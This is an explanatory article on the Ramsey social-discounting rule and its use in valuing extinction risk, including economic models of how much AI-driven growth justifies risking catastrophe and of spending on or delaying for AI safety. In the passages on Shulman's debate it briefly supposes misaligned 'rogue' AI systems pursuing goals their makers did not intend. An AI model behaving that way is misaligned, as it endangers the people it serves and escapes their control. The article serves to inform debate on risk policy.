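# The Ramsey rule for social discounting and its use in the economics of AI risk

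## What is the Ramsey rule, and where do its numbers come from?

The Ramsey rule is a formula in economics for comparing benefits that arrive at different times. It gives the social discount rate r, the yearly rate at which a public decision-maker reduces the value of later benefits measured in money:

r = δ + ηg

Here δ (delta) is the utility discount rate, the yearly rate at which later wellbeing itself counts for less, g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people grow richer. The rule is named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who wrote on the theory of saving in 1928. Governments use it to appraise long-lived public projects and climate policy. More recently, economists and philosophers have applied it to human extinction, to the gains and dangers of faster growth from AI,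 and to the question of what interest rates imply about investors' expectations of AI.

### Deriving the rule

In this literature, consumption means everything people use or enjoy that economists can price, including goods such as clean air whose price must be estimated. Utility is the wellbeing a person gets from consumption, and marginal utility is the extra wellbeing from one more dollar of it. Marginal utility falls as consumption rises, so an extra dollar does more for someone living on $5,000 a year than for someone living on $50,000. Discounting means multiplying a future amount by a factor, normally below one, to find its value today. At a constant rate r, the factor after t years is e^(−rt). At 5%, $100 due next year is worth about $95 now, and $100 due in a century is worth less than a dollar.

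The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, sets out the standard derivation. A planner treats everyone alive at a given date as equally rich and adds up utility over time:

V = ∫ e^(−δt) u(c(t)) dt

where c(t) is consumption per person at time t and u(c) is the utility it yields. (Greaves also multiplies by the number of people alive. That number drops out of the result, because a dollar shared among N people gives each of them only 1/N of a dollar.)

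An extra dollar at time t raises the total by e^(−δt)u′(c(t)), where u′ is marginal utility. An extra dollar today would raise it by u′(c(0)). The value today of the later dollar is the first amount divided by the second.

To turn that ratio into a number, economists usually assume that u(c) = c^(1−η)/(1−η), mainly because the mathematics is easy. Marginal utility is then c^(−η), and a rise of 1% in consumption lowers the value of an extra dollar by about η percent. With η at 1, where a logarithm replaces the formula, a person twice as rich gets half as much from the dollar. With η at 2 the person gets a quarter as much. If consumption grows steadily at the rate g, marginal utility shrinks by the factor e^(−ηgt), so the later dollar is worth

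e^(−δt) × e^(−ηgt) = e^(−(δ + ηg)t)

Its worth therefore falls at the rate δ + ηg.

The economist Christian Gollier (2024), in *Discounting*, derives the ηg part without the algebra by comparing John with Croesus, who consumes twice as much. Suppose people who do not know which of the two they will be would accept John losing a dollar only if Croesus gained at least four. Consumption that grows at 2% a year doubles in 35 years, so people today are in John's position and their successors are in Croesus's. Each dollar invested for the successors should therefore return at least four dollars after 35 years, which is 4% a year. In a shrinking economy, the same reasoning gives a negative rate.

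### Ramsey's paper and the two parts of δ

Ramsey's own question, in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), was how much of its income a nation should save. He answered that the rate of saving, multiplied by the marginal utility of money, should equal the gap between present enjoyment and the highest attainable level, which he called Bliss. He illustrated this with invented utilities. In his example, a family with £500 a year should save about £300 and live on £200. He gave that standard of living a utility of 3 and Bliss a utility of 8, so the gap is 5, which equals £300 times a marginal utility of 1/60 per pound. Ramsey admitted that this was far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

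That calculation gives later enjoyment full weight. Ramsey called discounting it "ethically indefensible", but he also worked out the discounted case, where he separated discounting utility from discounting money. Someone who can lend at the interest rate r must be equally pleased with £1 now and £(1 + r) in a year. The same person may discount utility at a different rate, because the marginal utility of money changes as their spending rises or falls. In Ramsey's equation for this case, marginal utility falls at a rate equal to the interest rate minus the utility discount rate. Writing that rate of fall as ηg gives the modern rule.

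The 1928 paper does not contain the rule in that form. Ramsey took the interest rate as given and solved for saving, whereas modern users take growth as given and solve for the rate. The paper was neglected for about 35 years, according to Gaspard's *Ramsey's theory of National Saving* (2009). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) attributes the neglect to the Great Depression, when unemployment mattered more than the long run. Attanasio's *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving* dates the theory of optimal growth that grew out of Ramsey's paper to work by David Cass and Tjalling Koopmans in 1965.

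Ramsey also assumed that the community lasts for ever. Without that assumption δ has two parts. If humanity faces a constant yearly chance h of coming to an end, the probability that anyone is alive in t years is e^(−ht), and the expected utility of that year shrinks by the same factor. A planner may also give wellbeing less weight merely because it comes later, at a rate ρ (rho). Multiplying e^(−ρt) by e^(−ht) gives

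δ = ρ + h

Economists call ρ the rate of pure time preference and h the hazard rate. The value of ρ is a disputed moral judgement, while h is a forecast. A planner who weighs all generations equally still has a positive δ as long as extinction is possible.

Authors use different letters, so two formulas that look alike may differ in meaning. Ramsey wrote ρ for the whole rate at which he discounted utility. Greaves writes δ and calls it pure time preference, Gollier writes γ for η, and some economists of AI risk use δ for the chance of extinction alone.

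### Stern and Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over the inputs is about climate change, between Nicholas Stern, the economist who wrote the Stern Review for the British government, and the American economist William Nordhaus. *Discounting for climate change*, an earlier version of Greaves's 2017 survey, tabulates their values. Stern used a δ of 0.1%, an η of 1 and a g of 1.3%, which give an r of 1.4%. In 2008, Nordhaus used a δ of 1%, an η of 2 and a g of 2%, which give an r of 5%.

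At Stern's rate, a million dollars of damage a hundred years from now is worth about $247,000 today, and at Nordhaus's about $6,700. A government that followed Stern should therefore be willing to pay about 37 times as much to prevent it as one that followed Nordhaus. Even half a percentage point matters over a century. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, give Nordhaus's long-term rate as 4.5%, which would make the same damage worth about $11,100.

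Stern's δ of 0.1% a year includes no pure time preference (ρ is zero). As Greaves notes, it consists entirely of h, the risk that humanity will not exist, which compounds to about 9.5% over a century. Nordhaus chose his δ of 1%, along with η, so that the rule would match the returns investors actually earn. But market returns alone cannot determine δ. With growth at 2%, a return of 5% fits both a δ of 1% with an η of 2 and a δ of 3% with an η of 1.

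Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, objected that Stern's conclusions depended on a near-zero time discount rate combined with a specific utility function. In the arithmetic, η and g matter more than the time discount rate, δ, though public argument has focused on δ. If only Stern's δ is raised, to 1%, the million dollars is worth about $100,000, whereas with his δ and Nordhaus's η and g it is worth about $16,600. A 2005 French government report set δ at zero, η at 2 and g at 2%, which still gave a discount rate of 4% for the first thirty years.

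### An ethical instruction or a description of markets

Stern and Nordhaus also interpreted the rule in different ways. On the prescriptive reading, the government chooses δ and η on moral grounds, forecasts g, and uses the resulting rate. The British Treasury and the German Environment Agency have followed this reading. On the descriptive reading, the rule explains how interest rates arise. A household that discounts its own future utility at δ and expects its consumption to grow at g will lend only for a return of at least δ + ηg. The market rate settles where such households are content with what they save, and the government takes its discount rate from the market.

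The usual argument for using market rates is opportunity cost. Gollier argues that if a safe investment turns one dollar into four over 35 years, it makes no sense to put the dollar into a safe project that returns less. Others argue that using market rates is democratic because they reflect how citizens themselves trade off the present against the future.

Both arguments rely on markets carrying more information than they probably do. Private returns exclude an investment's harms and benefits to third parties, and Greaves calls the assumption that private and social returns coincide "wildly implausible". In *Choosing the Future*, Millner and Heal (2021) add that problems would remain even with perfect markets, including investors' mistaken beliefs and the position of later generations. They are about as critical of the ethical approach. Small changes in its parameters have enormous effects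 on the present value of distant payoffs, no scientific finding can settle the parameters, and critics find it paternalistic for a planner to impose them.

Part of the conflict goes away once it is clear what each rate compares a project with. Greaves points out that the prescriptive rate tests whether a project is better than consuming the money now, while the return on capital tests whether it is better than some other investment. Suppose the ethical rate is 2%, the return on capital is 5% and a project yields 3%. The project is then better than spending the money today, but worse than investing it elsewhere. The comparison with other investments settles little in practice unless somebody will actually make the other investment and leave the proceeds to the same future people.

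### Estimating η

The parameter η is hard to measure partly because the standard model uses it to represent the planner's aversion to three different things, which are risk, inequality between people alive at the same time, and inequality between generations. Only the last of these enters the simple rule, but most of the evidence concerns the other two.

Thought experiments are one source of values for η. The economist Arthur Okun imagined carrying money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket and asked how much leakage would be tolerable. In Greaves's example, someone is indifferent between one pair of people with £100,000 and £20,000 and another pair with £60,000 and £30,000. The richer person has £40,000 less in the second pair and the poorer person has only £10,000 more, so three quarters of the money has leaked away. Indifference between the pairs implies an η of about 1.2. People's answer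 to the story of John and Croesus, four dollars for one, implies an η of 2.

Estimates of η from behaviour also vary widely. Among the studies Greaves collects, data on how much insurance people buy put η between 2 and 4. A questionnaire about choices on behalf of grandchildren gave medians of 2 to 3 for risk and about 2 for inequality. Tax schedules also yield an estimate if we assume the government wants every taxpayer to give up the same amount of utility. Stern used this method in 1977 and found 1.97 for British taxes of 1973–4, while the schedules of the late 1990s imply 1.3 to 1.4. If his Review had used 1.97 instead of 1, its discount rate would have been about 2.7%, and the million dollars of damage would have been worth about $70,000.

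Economists can also judge values of ρ and η by the saving rates they imply. Kenneth Arrow calculated that, under conditions that seem plausible, a planner with no pure time preference would have people save more than two thirds of their income. Some economists conclude that ρ must be positive. Others conclude that η must be higher than Arrow assumed, since a higher η makes sacrificing for richer successors less attractive.

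None of this evidence determines η precisely. The tax estimates depend on an arbitrary choice of what counts as equal sacrifice, and most methods assume that η is the same for rich and poor. The η implied by people's insurance purchases is also not necessarily the one a government ought to apply between generations.

### What the experts answer

In 2014, Drupp and colleagues wrote to 627 economists who had published on discounting in leading journals and asked for their own numbers. Of these, 185 gave figures. The questions were about global averages over more than a hundred years.

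| Quantity | Mean | Median | Most common answer | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (% a year) | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 to 8 |
| η | 1.35 | 1 | 1 | 0 to 5 |
| Growth g (% a year) | 1.70 | 1.60 | 2 | −2 to 5 |
| Risk-free interest rate (% a year) | 2.38 | 2 | 2 | 0 to 6 |
| Recommended social discount rate (% a year) | 2.27 | 2 | 2 | 0 to 10 |

The questionnaire asked for the "rate of societal pure time preference (or utility discount rate)" without separating ρ from δ, so the replies do not show how much of each figure was an allowance for extinction. About 38% of respondents gave a value between 0 and 0.1%, close to Stern's. Most wanted to give some weight to both ethics and markets, with a median weight of 70% on ethics.

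More than three quarters of respondents would accept a discount rate of 2%, and 92% were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%. Drupp and colleagues see a surprising degree of consensus in these answers, but rates within that range give very different present values over long periods. A million dollars a century from now is worth about $368,000 today at 1% and about $50,000 at 3%.

Most of the experts did not follow the simple rule. When Drupp and colleagues calculated δ + ηg from each person's own answers, the mean was 3.48%, above the 2.27% that the same people recommended. Uncertainty about growth is one reason. A cautious planner saves more when the future might turn out poor, so an extended version of the rule subtracts ½η(η + 1)σ² when growth varies randomly from year to year with variance σ². By one estimate, that correction averages about one percentage point globally, which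 would account for much of the gap. Respondents who raised uncertainty in their comments recommended rates about 0.7 points lower than the others. Those who wrote about the growing scarcity of environmental goods, which money may not replace, recommended rates almost one point lower.

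## Should the risk of extinction be discounted by the same rule?

In most of the examples so far, ηg made up more than half of the discount rate. In *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) argues that this term does not apply to human extinction.

In Appendix A of the book, Ord argues that the term ηg belongs in the rule because extra money helps people less when they already have plenty. But richer people would, if anything, have more to lose by dying out, so he sets ηg at zero when the benefit is survival, which leaves δ. He also rejects pure time preference, so δ consists only of h, the yearly chance of extinction, which he calls the catastrophe rate.

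Broome (1994), in *Discounting the future*, had already argued that a person can consistently discount future commodities without discounting future wellbeing. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a discount rate measure the costs of climate change*, argued that the growth term does not apply to the most important long-term costs of climate change either.

### Why ηg cancels

Ord makes the point in words, but it also follows from the algebra of the rule. A year of life at time t yields utility u(c(t)), counting from zero for not being alive. Dividing by the utility of one more dollar at that time gives the value of the year in money, u(c(t))/u′(c(t)). The Ramsey rule then multiplies this sum by the discount factor e^(−(δ + ηg)t), which is another way of writing e^(−δt)u′(c(t))/u′(c₀), where c₀ is consumption today. The product is

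[u(c(t))/u′(c(t))] × e^(−δt) × [u′(c(t))/u′(c₀)] = e^(−δt) u(c(t))/u′(c₀)

The later marginal utility, u′(c(t)), cancels, which also removes ηg, because ηg is the rate at which marginal utility falls. An extra dollar adds less to the welfare of richer people, so they would pay more dollars for a year of life.

Suppose that u(c) = 7 − 1/c, which makes η equal to 2, and that consumption today is 1. A year of life today is then worth 6 times today's annual consumption. After a century of 2% growth, consumption is about 7.4, the utility of a year is 6.86, and a year of life is worth about 375 times today's annual consumption. Discounting that value for a century at ηg = 4% divides it by about 55, which gives 6.86 again. Before discounting for δ, a year of life in a century is therefore worth slightly more than a year today.

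It is a mistake to apply today's money value of life to the future and then discount it at the full rate. In the example, doing so would turn 6 into 0.11, about a sixtieth of the right answer.

The number 7 in the utility function has no effect on the Ramsey rule, which depends only on marginal utility. But it is crucial for extinction, because it determines how good a life is compared with no life. The standard model also takes the size of the population as given. Greaves notes that using the model to compare populations of different sizes commits the planner to total utilitarianism, the view that the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's wellbeing.

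People who think nobody loses anything by never being born will not accept that sum. In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek describe the strictest version of this view, that only people now alive count. A planner who held it would discount at those people's death rate, about 0.8% a year, whatever the risk of extinction.

### For and against pure time preference

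Ord reports that philosophers almost unanimously reject pure time preference, mainly because they see no reason for it. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020) argue against it in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting* by comparing two lives that are identical except for their dates. At a ρ of 2% a year, a life that begins in 35 years counts for half as much as one that begins now, which they regard as discrimination by date of birth.

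Even low discount rates have extreme effects over longer periods. *The discount rate is not zero* (2022), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a million people alive 1,500 years from now. At 1% a year, their combined wellbeing counts for about a third as much as one person's today.

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, objected in 1984 that the usual reasons for discounting concern something other than time. Future people may be richer on average, but some of them will be poor, and their wellbeing should not count for less because they have rich contemporaries. If the worry is that humanity may not survive, the planner should include the chance of survival in the forecast. Beard and Kaczmarek see this last point as mostly a difference of wording, since discounting by h does include that chance in the forecast.

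On the other side, economists point to the high saving that a planner without pure time preference would demand, such as Arrow's two thirds of income. One reply is that a limit on how much a generation can be required to give up would solve this problem without making later wellbeing less valuable. Tarsney adds that if heavy demands justified discounting, they would also justify discounting the claims of today's global poor. Mintz-Woo disagrees, arguing in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* that the demands of saving can support discounting.

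A more technical argument for giving later utilities less weight is that undiscounted sums can be infinite. If humanity might last for ever and every year counts equally, a future with a wellbeing of 2 a year and one with 1 a year both add up to infinity, so the planner cannot rank them by their totals. The economist Tjalling Koopmans showed that no complete and consistent ranking of all infinite futures meets some modest conditions unless later utilities get less weight.

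Chichilnisky and colleagues answer that h can make the sum of wellbeing finite without ρ. If the chance of survival falls fast enough, the expected number of people who will ever live is finite, and so is the sum of their wellbeing, provided that each person's utility has an upper and a lower limit. They justify this assumption about survival by citing dangers that people can never wholly remove, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and the gradual brightening of the sun. Their argument would fail if humanity had a real chance of lasting for ever. Even then, ρ would be an arbitrary remedy, because it would be added to make the sum finite and not to reflect any belief about what later lives are worth.

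A few philosophers defend favouring nearer generations on the grounds that people have special obligations to those close to them. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggests that the present generation as a whole may care more about its children than about more distant descendants. Strictly, this argument justifies discounting by distance in the family tree.

Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends discounting for time itself. He imagines someone locked in a bunker who can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other 6,000 people in seventy years. Many of the people he asked would stop the first. Lloyd's explanation is that the person in the bunker and the people threatened by the first missile can influence almost exactly the same future events. He thinks sharing this responsibility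 creates a special obligation, as friendship does.

Beard and Kaczmarek doubt this explanation. Former slave owners would share a duty to make reparations, but it would be absurd if they therefore owed each other more. Lloyd's view would not support a constant discount rate in any case. At any constant rate, one life today eventually outweighs a billion lives in the far future. Lloyd finds this extremely implausible, so he argues that the discount must level off before later lives lose all their weight. His claim is also about duties, and it is compatible with later deaths being just as bad as earlier ones.

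### Why the future path of h matters

With ρ at zero, the value of preventing extinction depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. Suppose that every century carries a 1-in-6 risk. Ord gives this figure for existential catastrophe this century, a category that includes permanent collapse as well as extinction. If each century that humanity completes has the same value, the expected number of completed centuries is

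5/6 + (5/6)² + (5/6)³ + … = 5

Removing only this century's risk makes the first term 1 and raises the total to 6, a gain of one century. The gain would be the same if the constant risk were 1 in 100, because the total would rise from 99 to 100.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 1 in 10,000 per century after this one, and a 90% chance that it stays at 1 in 6. In the safe case, humanity could expect another 9,999 centuries. Surviving this century is then worth

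1 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 9,999 ≈ 1,005 centuries

Removing a 1-in-6 chance of losing all of that value is worth a sixth of the total, or about 168 centuries. Almost all of this comes from the 10% chance of safety.

The result is very sensitive to the rate of pure time preference. At 0.5% a year, the median answer in the survey by Drupp and colleagues, each century counts for about 61% as much as the one before, and the gain falls from 168 centuries to about a third of a century. A discount that levels off, as Lloyd proposes, reduces the gain much less. If later centuries always count for at least a tenth as much as this one, the gain is still about 17 centuries. Ord's later paper *Robust Longterm Comparisons* looks for comparisons that hold whatever the discount rate.

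In 1998, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that a planner who is unsure of the discount rate should average the discount factors, not the rates. The effective rate then falls over time towards the lowest rate the planner considers possible.

Suppose that h, the annual risk of extinction, is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%. Humanity's chance of surviving a thousand years is about 37% at the lower rate and almost zero at the higher one, so the overall chance is about 18%. Averaging the two rates first would give 0.55% a year and a survival chance of 0.4%. The effective rate, meaning the constant annual rate that gives the same overall chance of survival, is 0.45% over a century, 0.17% over a thousand years and 0.11% over ten thousand.

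Economists dispute Weitzman's premise when the uncertain rate is a market return. When the rate is h, the premise follows from ordinary probability, because the overall chance of survival is the average of the chances in each case. Ord concludes that the distant future should be discounted as if humanity were in the safest of the worlds he finds plausible.

### Will the risk fall far enough?

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, uses a model of Ord's to argue that high estimates of extinction risk weaken the case for treating prevention as astronomically valuable. If the danger persists, there is little future left to protect. The case can be rescued if the risk soon drops to a very low level, an idea that Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. He calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk is 20% per century during the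 dangerous period:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

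Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and later technology will be more powerful still. Those who hope that humanity will grow wiser say little about how that would happen. Thorstad argues that even a world government would have at most about twenty times as many people to protect as a country with 5% of the world's population, so unity alone could not make safety thousands of times more important to those in charge. Safety technology can also add to the danger, since a system for deflecting asteroids could send one towards the Earth.

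*The discount rate is not zero* draws a similar conclusion from similar premises, namely that old threats persist, new ones keep appearing, and dangerous technologies become cheaper and easier to obtain. The essay therefore assumes a long-run extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, or about 1% per century, which gives humanity an expected 8,200 more years. That rate also has odd consequences. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a comment on another model with the same yearly risk, points out that humanity would have about a 1 in 10⁴³ chance of lasting another million years.

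Commenting on the essay, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that the risk of extinction will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives that long. He expected cheap detection and sterilisation to stop engineered diseases, settlements in space to survive local disasters, and well-behaved AI systems to hold off dangerous ones and enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction. Shulman put the chance of reaching such a state above 50%. He said that expecting a future as short as the essay's requires more than 99% confidence that humanity will never reach it.

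Another commenter suggested that misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their makers did not intend, could still pose a risk of 1% to 5% per century. Shulman answered that well-behaved systems would vastly outnumber any rogue ones, and estimated the remaining risk at around 1 in a million per century.

Shulman is right that a modest chance of lasting safety is enough to make the expected future very long. If safety means his figure of 1 in a million, a 0.1% chance of reaching it after this century is worth the same 168 centuries as a 10% chance of the risk falling to 1 in 10,000. But the answer then depends on small probabilities of enormously long futures. Nobody can estimate these probabilities well, and philosophers disagree about how much weight they deserve. Several of Shulman's reasons also assume that people first succeed in making advanced AI safe. Thorstad explicitly leaves aside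 the argument that AI might end the dangerous period, so his paper does not answer the most important part of Shulman's case.

### When a policy changes h

Discounting by h works for a project that has no effect on humanity's chances, such as a dam that will supply water in 2100.

A policy that changes the risk of extinction needs a different calculation. If the annual risk h is constant, ρ is zero and each year of humanity's existence has the same value, the expected future is worth 1/h years. At a risk of 0.1% a year, that is 1,000 years. Permanently halving h raises it to 2,000. An analyst who kept discounting at 0.1% would get 1,000 years with or without the policy and conclude that it had no benefit.

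Beard and Kaczmarek, following the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, therefore allow discounting only for background risk, the part that does not depend on the decision at hand. When the decision itself creates a risk of extinction, a planner must count all the wellbeing that extinction would prevent. In the same simple model, a technology with a one-time extinction risk of 1% shortens humanity's expected future by ten years when the background risk is 0.1% a year, and by a hundred years when it is 0.01%.

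Assuming a fixed hazard h is reasonable for supervolcanoes. Chichilnisky and colleagues explicitly make this assumption, treating the effect of human action on the hazard as negligible. The assumption cannot hold for dangers that people create, such as engineered pandemics or AI.

Large reductions in h are worth disproportionately more than small ones, because a lower h makes everything later more valuable. In Thorstad's version of the constant-risk model, with a risk of 20% in every century, cutting the risk in all centuries by 10% is worth five ninths of a century. Cutting it by 90%, a reduction nine times as large, is worth 45 centuries, or 81 times as much.

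## How much extinction risk is faster growth from AI worth?

A technology that endangers humanity may also make it much richer, so a planner has to weigh the gain in growth against the added risk. The Stanford economist Charles Jones studies this choice in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). The figures below come from an earlier version, his 2023 working paper *The A.I. Dilemma*.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

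In the simpler of Jones's two models, AI raises growth to 10% a year, about five times the American average of the past 150 years. Each year of use also carries a chance h of human extinction. The planner decides for how many years, T, to run the AI. To keep the mathematics easy, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Humanity survives with probability e^(−hT), and the survivors consume c = c₀e^(gT) for ever. With N people, expected wellbeing is

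e^(−hT) × N u(c₀e^(gT)) / ρ

One more year of AI brings a chance h of losing u(c), and it raises consumption by the fraction g, which is worth g × c × u′(c). The planner should stop when the two are equal. Dividing both by c × u′(c) gives

v(c) = g/h, where v(c) = u(c)/(c × u′(c))

Here v is the dollar value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption per person. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years, and consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so the ratio is about 6. As people grow richer, v rises, until a year of life is too valuable to risk for another year of growth.

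If h is 1%, the planner runs the AI until v reaches 10. With η at 1 and today's consumption set to 1, v equals 6 + ln c, so consumption has to grow to 55 times today's level, where ln c is 4. This takes 40 years of AI and carries a 33% risk of extinction. With η at 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, as in the earlier example, and v equals 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk.

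If h is 2%, g/h is 5, which is already below 6, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the value of η. The planner switches it on only if the yearly risk is below about 1.7%. Jones calls his two values of h "completely made up", yet with η at 1 the planner runs AI for 40 years under the lower value and never runs it under the higher one.

The answer also depends on whose consumption the planner uses. If η is 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth. Someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would accept less than 0.8%.

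### When the discount rate cancels

The condition v(c) = g/h contains neither ρ nor the size of the population. A lower ρ raises the value of the future that extinction would destroy, but it raises the value of the extra consumption in the same proportion.

Ord generalises this result in *Robust Longterm Comparisons*. Let V be the value of humanity's future, added up over time with any set of discount factors. A technology that multiplies everyone's wellbeing at every date by k turns V into kV. If humanity survives its introduction with probability s, the expected value is skV, which exceeds V whenever s is above 1/k. The result holds however the discount rate, the population and later extinction risks change over time, as long as the technology does not alter them. It also holds for a planner who adds up average wellbeing over time instead of total wellbeing.

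In the example with η at 2, wellbeing is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Even infinite consumption would therefore multiply it by at most 7/6, so if consumption would otherwise stay where it is, the planner should accept an extinction risk of at most 1 in 7, or about 14%. With η at 1 or below, utility has no ceiling, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing and prefers values above 1. However, when Drupp and colleagues surveyed economists about η, the most common answer was 1, which has this implication.

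Ord's example is a technology that makes life ten times better, which would be worth up to a 90% chance of extinction. He finds this "a little disconcerting", but points out that a planner should accept that much risk only if there is no safer way to get the benefit. Someone dying of thirst might pay a million dollars for a bottle of water, but would be foolish to do so next to a shop that sells it for a dollar. Most people who worry about extinction from AI want slower and more careful development rather than giving the technology up for good.

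### Growth that would happen anyway

The discount rate cancels only if AI multiplies wellbeing by the same factor at every date. If people would grow richer without AI, the advantage of AI shrinks over time, and the discount rate does not cancel. Houlden (2024), in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year to the simpler model and finds that the planner should run the AI for less time, and in some cases should not run it at all.

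Jones's richer model includes such growth from the start. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year. With AI, it may become infinite at once, but there is a one-time chance that everyone dies. The risk cutoff p* is the largest such chance the planner would accept.

With η at 2, wellbeing without AI is 7 − e^(−0.02t). It is one unit below the ceiling today, half a unit below in 35 years and about 0.14 below in a century. Infinite consumption would raise wellbeing to the ceiling, so its only benefit is closing this gap. Jones discounts total wellbeing at ρ minus the rate of population growth, or 2% a year in his baseline. At that rate the gap adds up to 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, and a future at the ceiling is worth 7/0.02 = 350. The cutoff p* is therefore 25/350, or 7.1%. If AI brought 10% growth instead of infinite consumption, p* would be 4.9%, only about two percentage points lower.

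If the effective discount rate falls to 0.55%, the gap is worth 39 and the whole future about 1,270, so p* is 3.1%. Most of the added weight falls on later centuries, when going without AI would reduce welfare only slightly but extinction would eliminate it. As the effective rate approaches zero, so does p*.

### Longer lives and larger populations

Lower discounting has the opposite effect if AI also reduces mortality. Jones supposes that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises the average lifespan from 100 years to 200.

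| What AI brings if humanity survives (η = 2) | p*, baseline discounting | p*, less discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite consumption | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 30% | 91% |

The large numbers in the second row come from population growth. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so with fewer deaths the population grows half a percentage point faster every year for ever. After a thousand years it is about 148 times as large as it would have been, and the planner counts everyone's wellbeing. AI therefore lowers the effective discount rate. In the baseline the rate drops from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth 7/0.015 = 467 with AI, compared with 325 without it, and p* is 30%. With less discounting the rate drops from 0.55% to 0.05%, which makes the future worth 14,000 with AI, compared with about 1,230 without it, and the planner would accept a 91% chance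 of extinction to get the future with AI.

Jones replies that permanently faster population growth is not essential. If a fixed number of people were born each year and each lived twice as long, the population would double once and then stay level, and a planner who did not discount at all would accept a risk of up to 50%. Longer lives can therefore justify large risks without endless population growth, but 50% is well below 91%. Both figures also depend on a larger population. If births fell enough to keep the population on its old path, longer lives would add no benefit in the model, and p* would return to 7.1% and 3.1%. That seems wrong too, since most people would rather live to 200 than have someone else replace them at 100.

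These figures come from the 2023 version. In the later version that Houlden summarises, people discount their own future at one rate and the planner discounts later generations at another.

### What a year of delay must achieve

Both of Jones's models compare using AI now with never using more of it. Ord notes that the discount rate does matter for a different choice, how long to wait for a lower risk. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from any of these papers.

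Suppose AI would raise wellbeing permanently from u to u⁺, at a small one-time risk of extinction, and that a year of safety work would lower this risk by an amount Δ. Waiting costs one year of the improvement, u⁺ − u. It also adds Δ to the chance of a future worth u⁺/ρ. The delay pays if Δ × u⁺/ρ is greater than u⁺ − u, which means that

Δ > ρ(1 − u/u⁺), approximately

With ρ at 1% and the 7/6 improvement from the earlier example, a year's delay has to cut the risk by about 0.14 percentage points to be worthwhile. If AI made life ten times better, the cut would have to be 0.9 points. Both thresholds are ten times lower with ρ at 0.1%, and with ρ at zero any reduction justifies a year's delay.

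Delay also harms people now alive, because some of them will die before AI can help them. If advanced AI would end ordinary death, a planner who counted only these people would have to add their yearly death rate, about 0.8%, to the threshold. The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this point of view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and concludes that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. But his abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), in many cases favours a brief pause between building the technology and fully deploying it.

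Whether a year of work can achieve such a cut depends on how productive safety research is. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an 18-month period in which AI advances from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%, which Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If a company gave all its computing power to safety research, the danger from an AI of a given ability would halve every 2.9 months. Doing safety research first and then resuming development at the old pace lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8% and delays no milestone by more than a year.

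A cut of that size is far above any of the thresholds here. But it depends on an assumed productivity of safety research, which Gan says nobody has measured. If safety research achieved nothing, there would be no reason to wait for it.

### Spending on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much a country should pay to make it safer. Jones uses the same $10 million value of life, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head.

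The baseline assumes that AI poses a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. With η at 2, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation gives no weight to future generations. If the planner also counts future people equal in number to the present population, each with twice as much life to lose as an average American today, the best spending level rises to 29.5% of GDP.

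The case for substantial spending therefore does not require a low ρ, but it does depend on guesses about how much the spending would reduce the risk. When Jones drew the uncertain inputs at random ten million times, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the draws, where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

### Is stopping safe?

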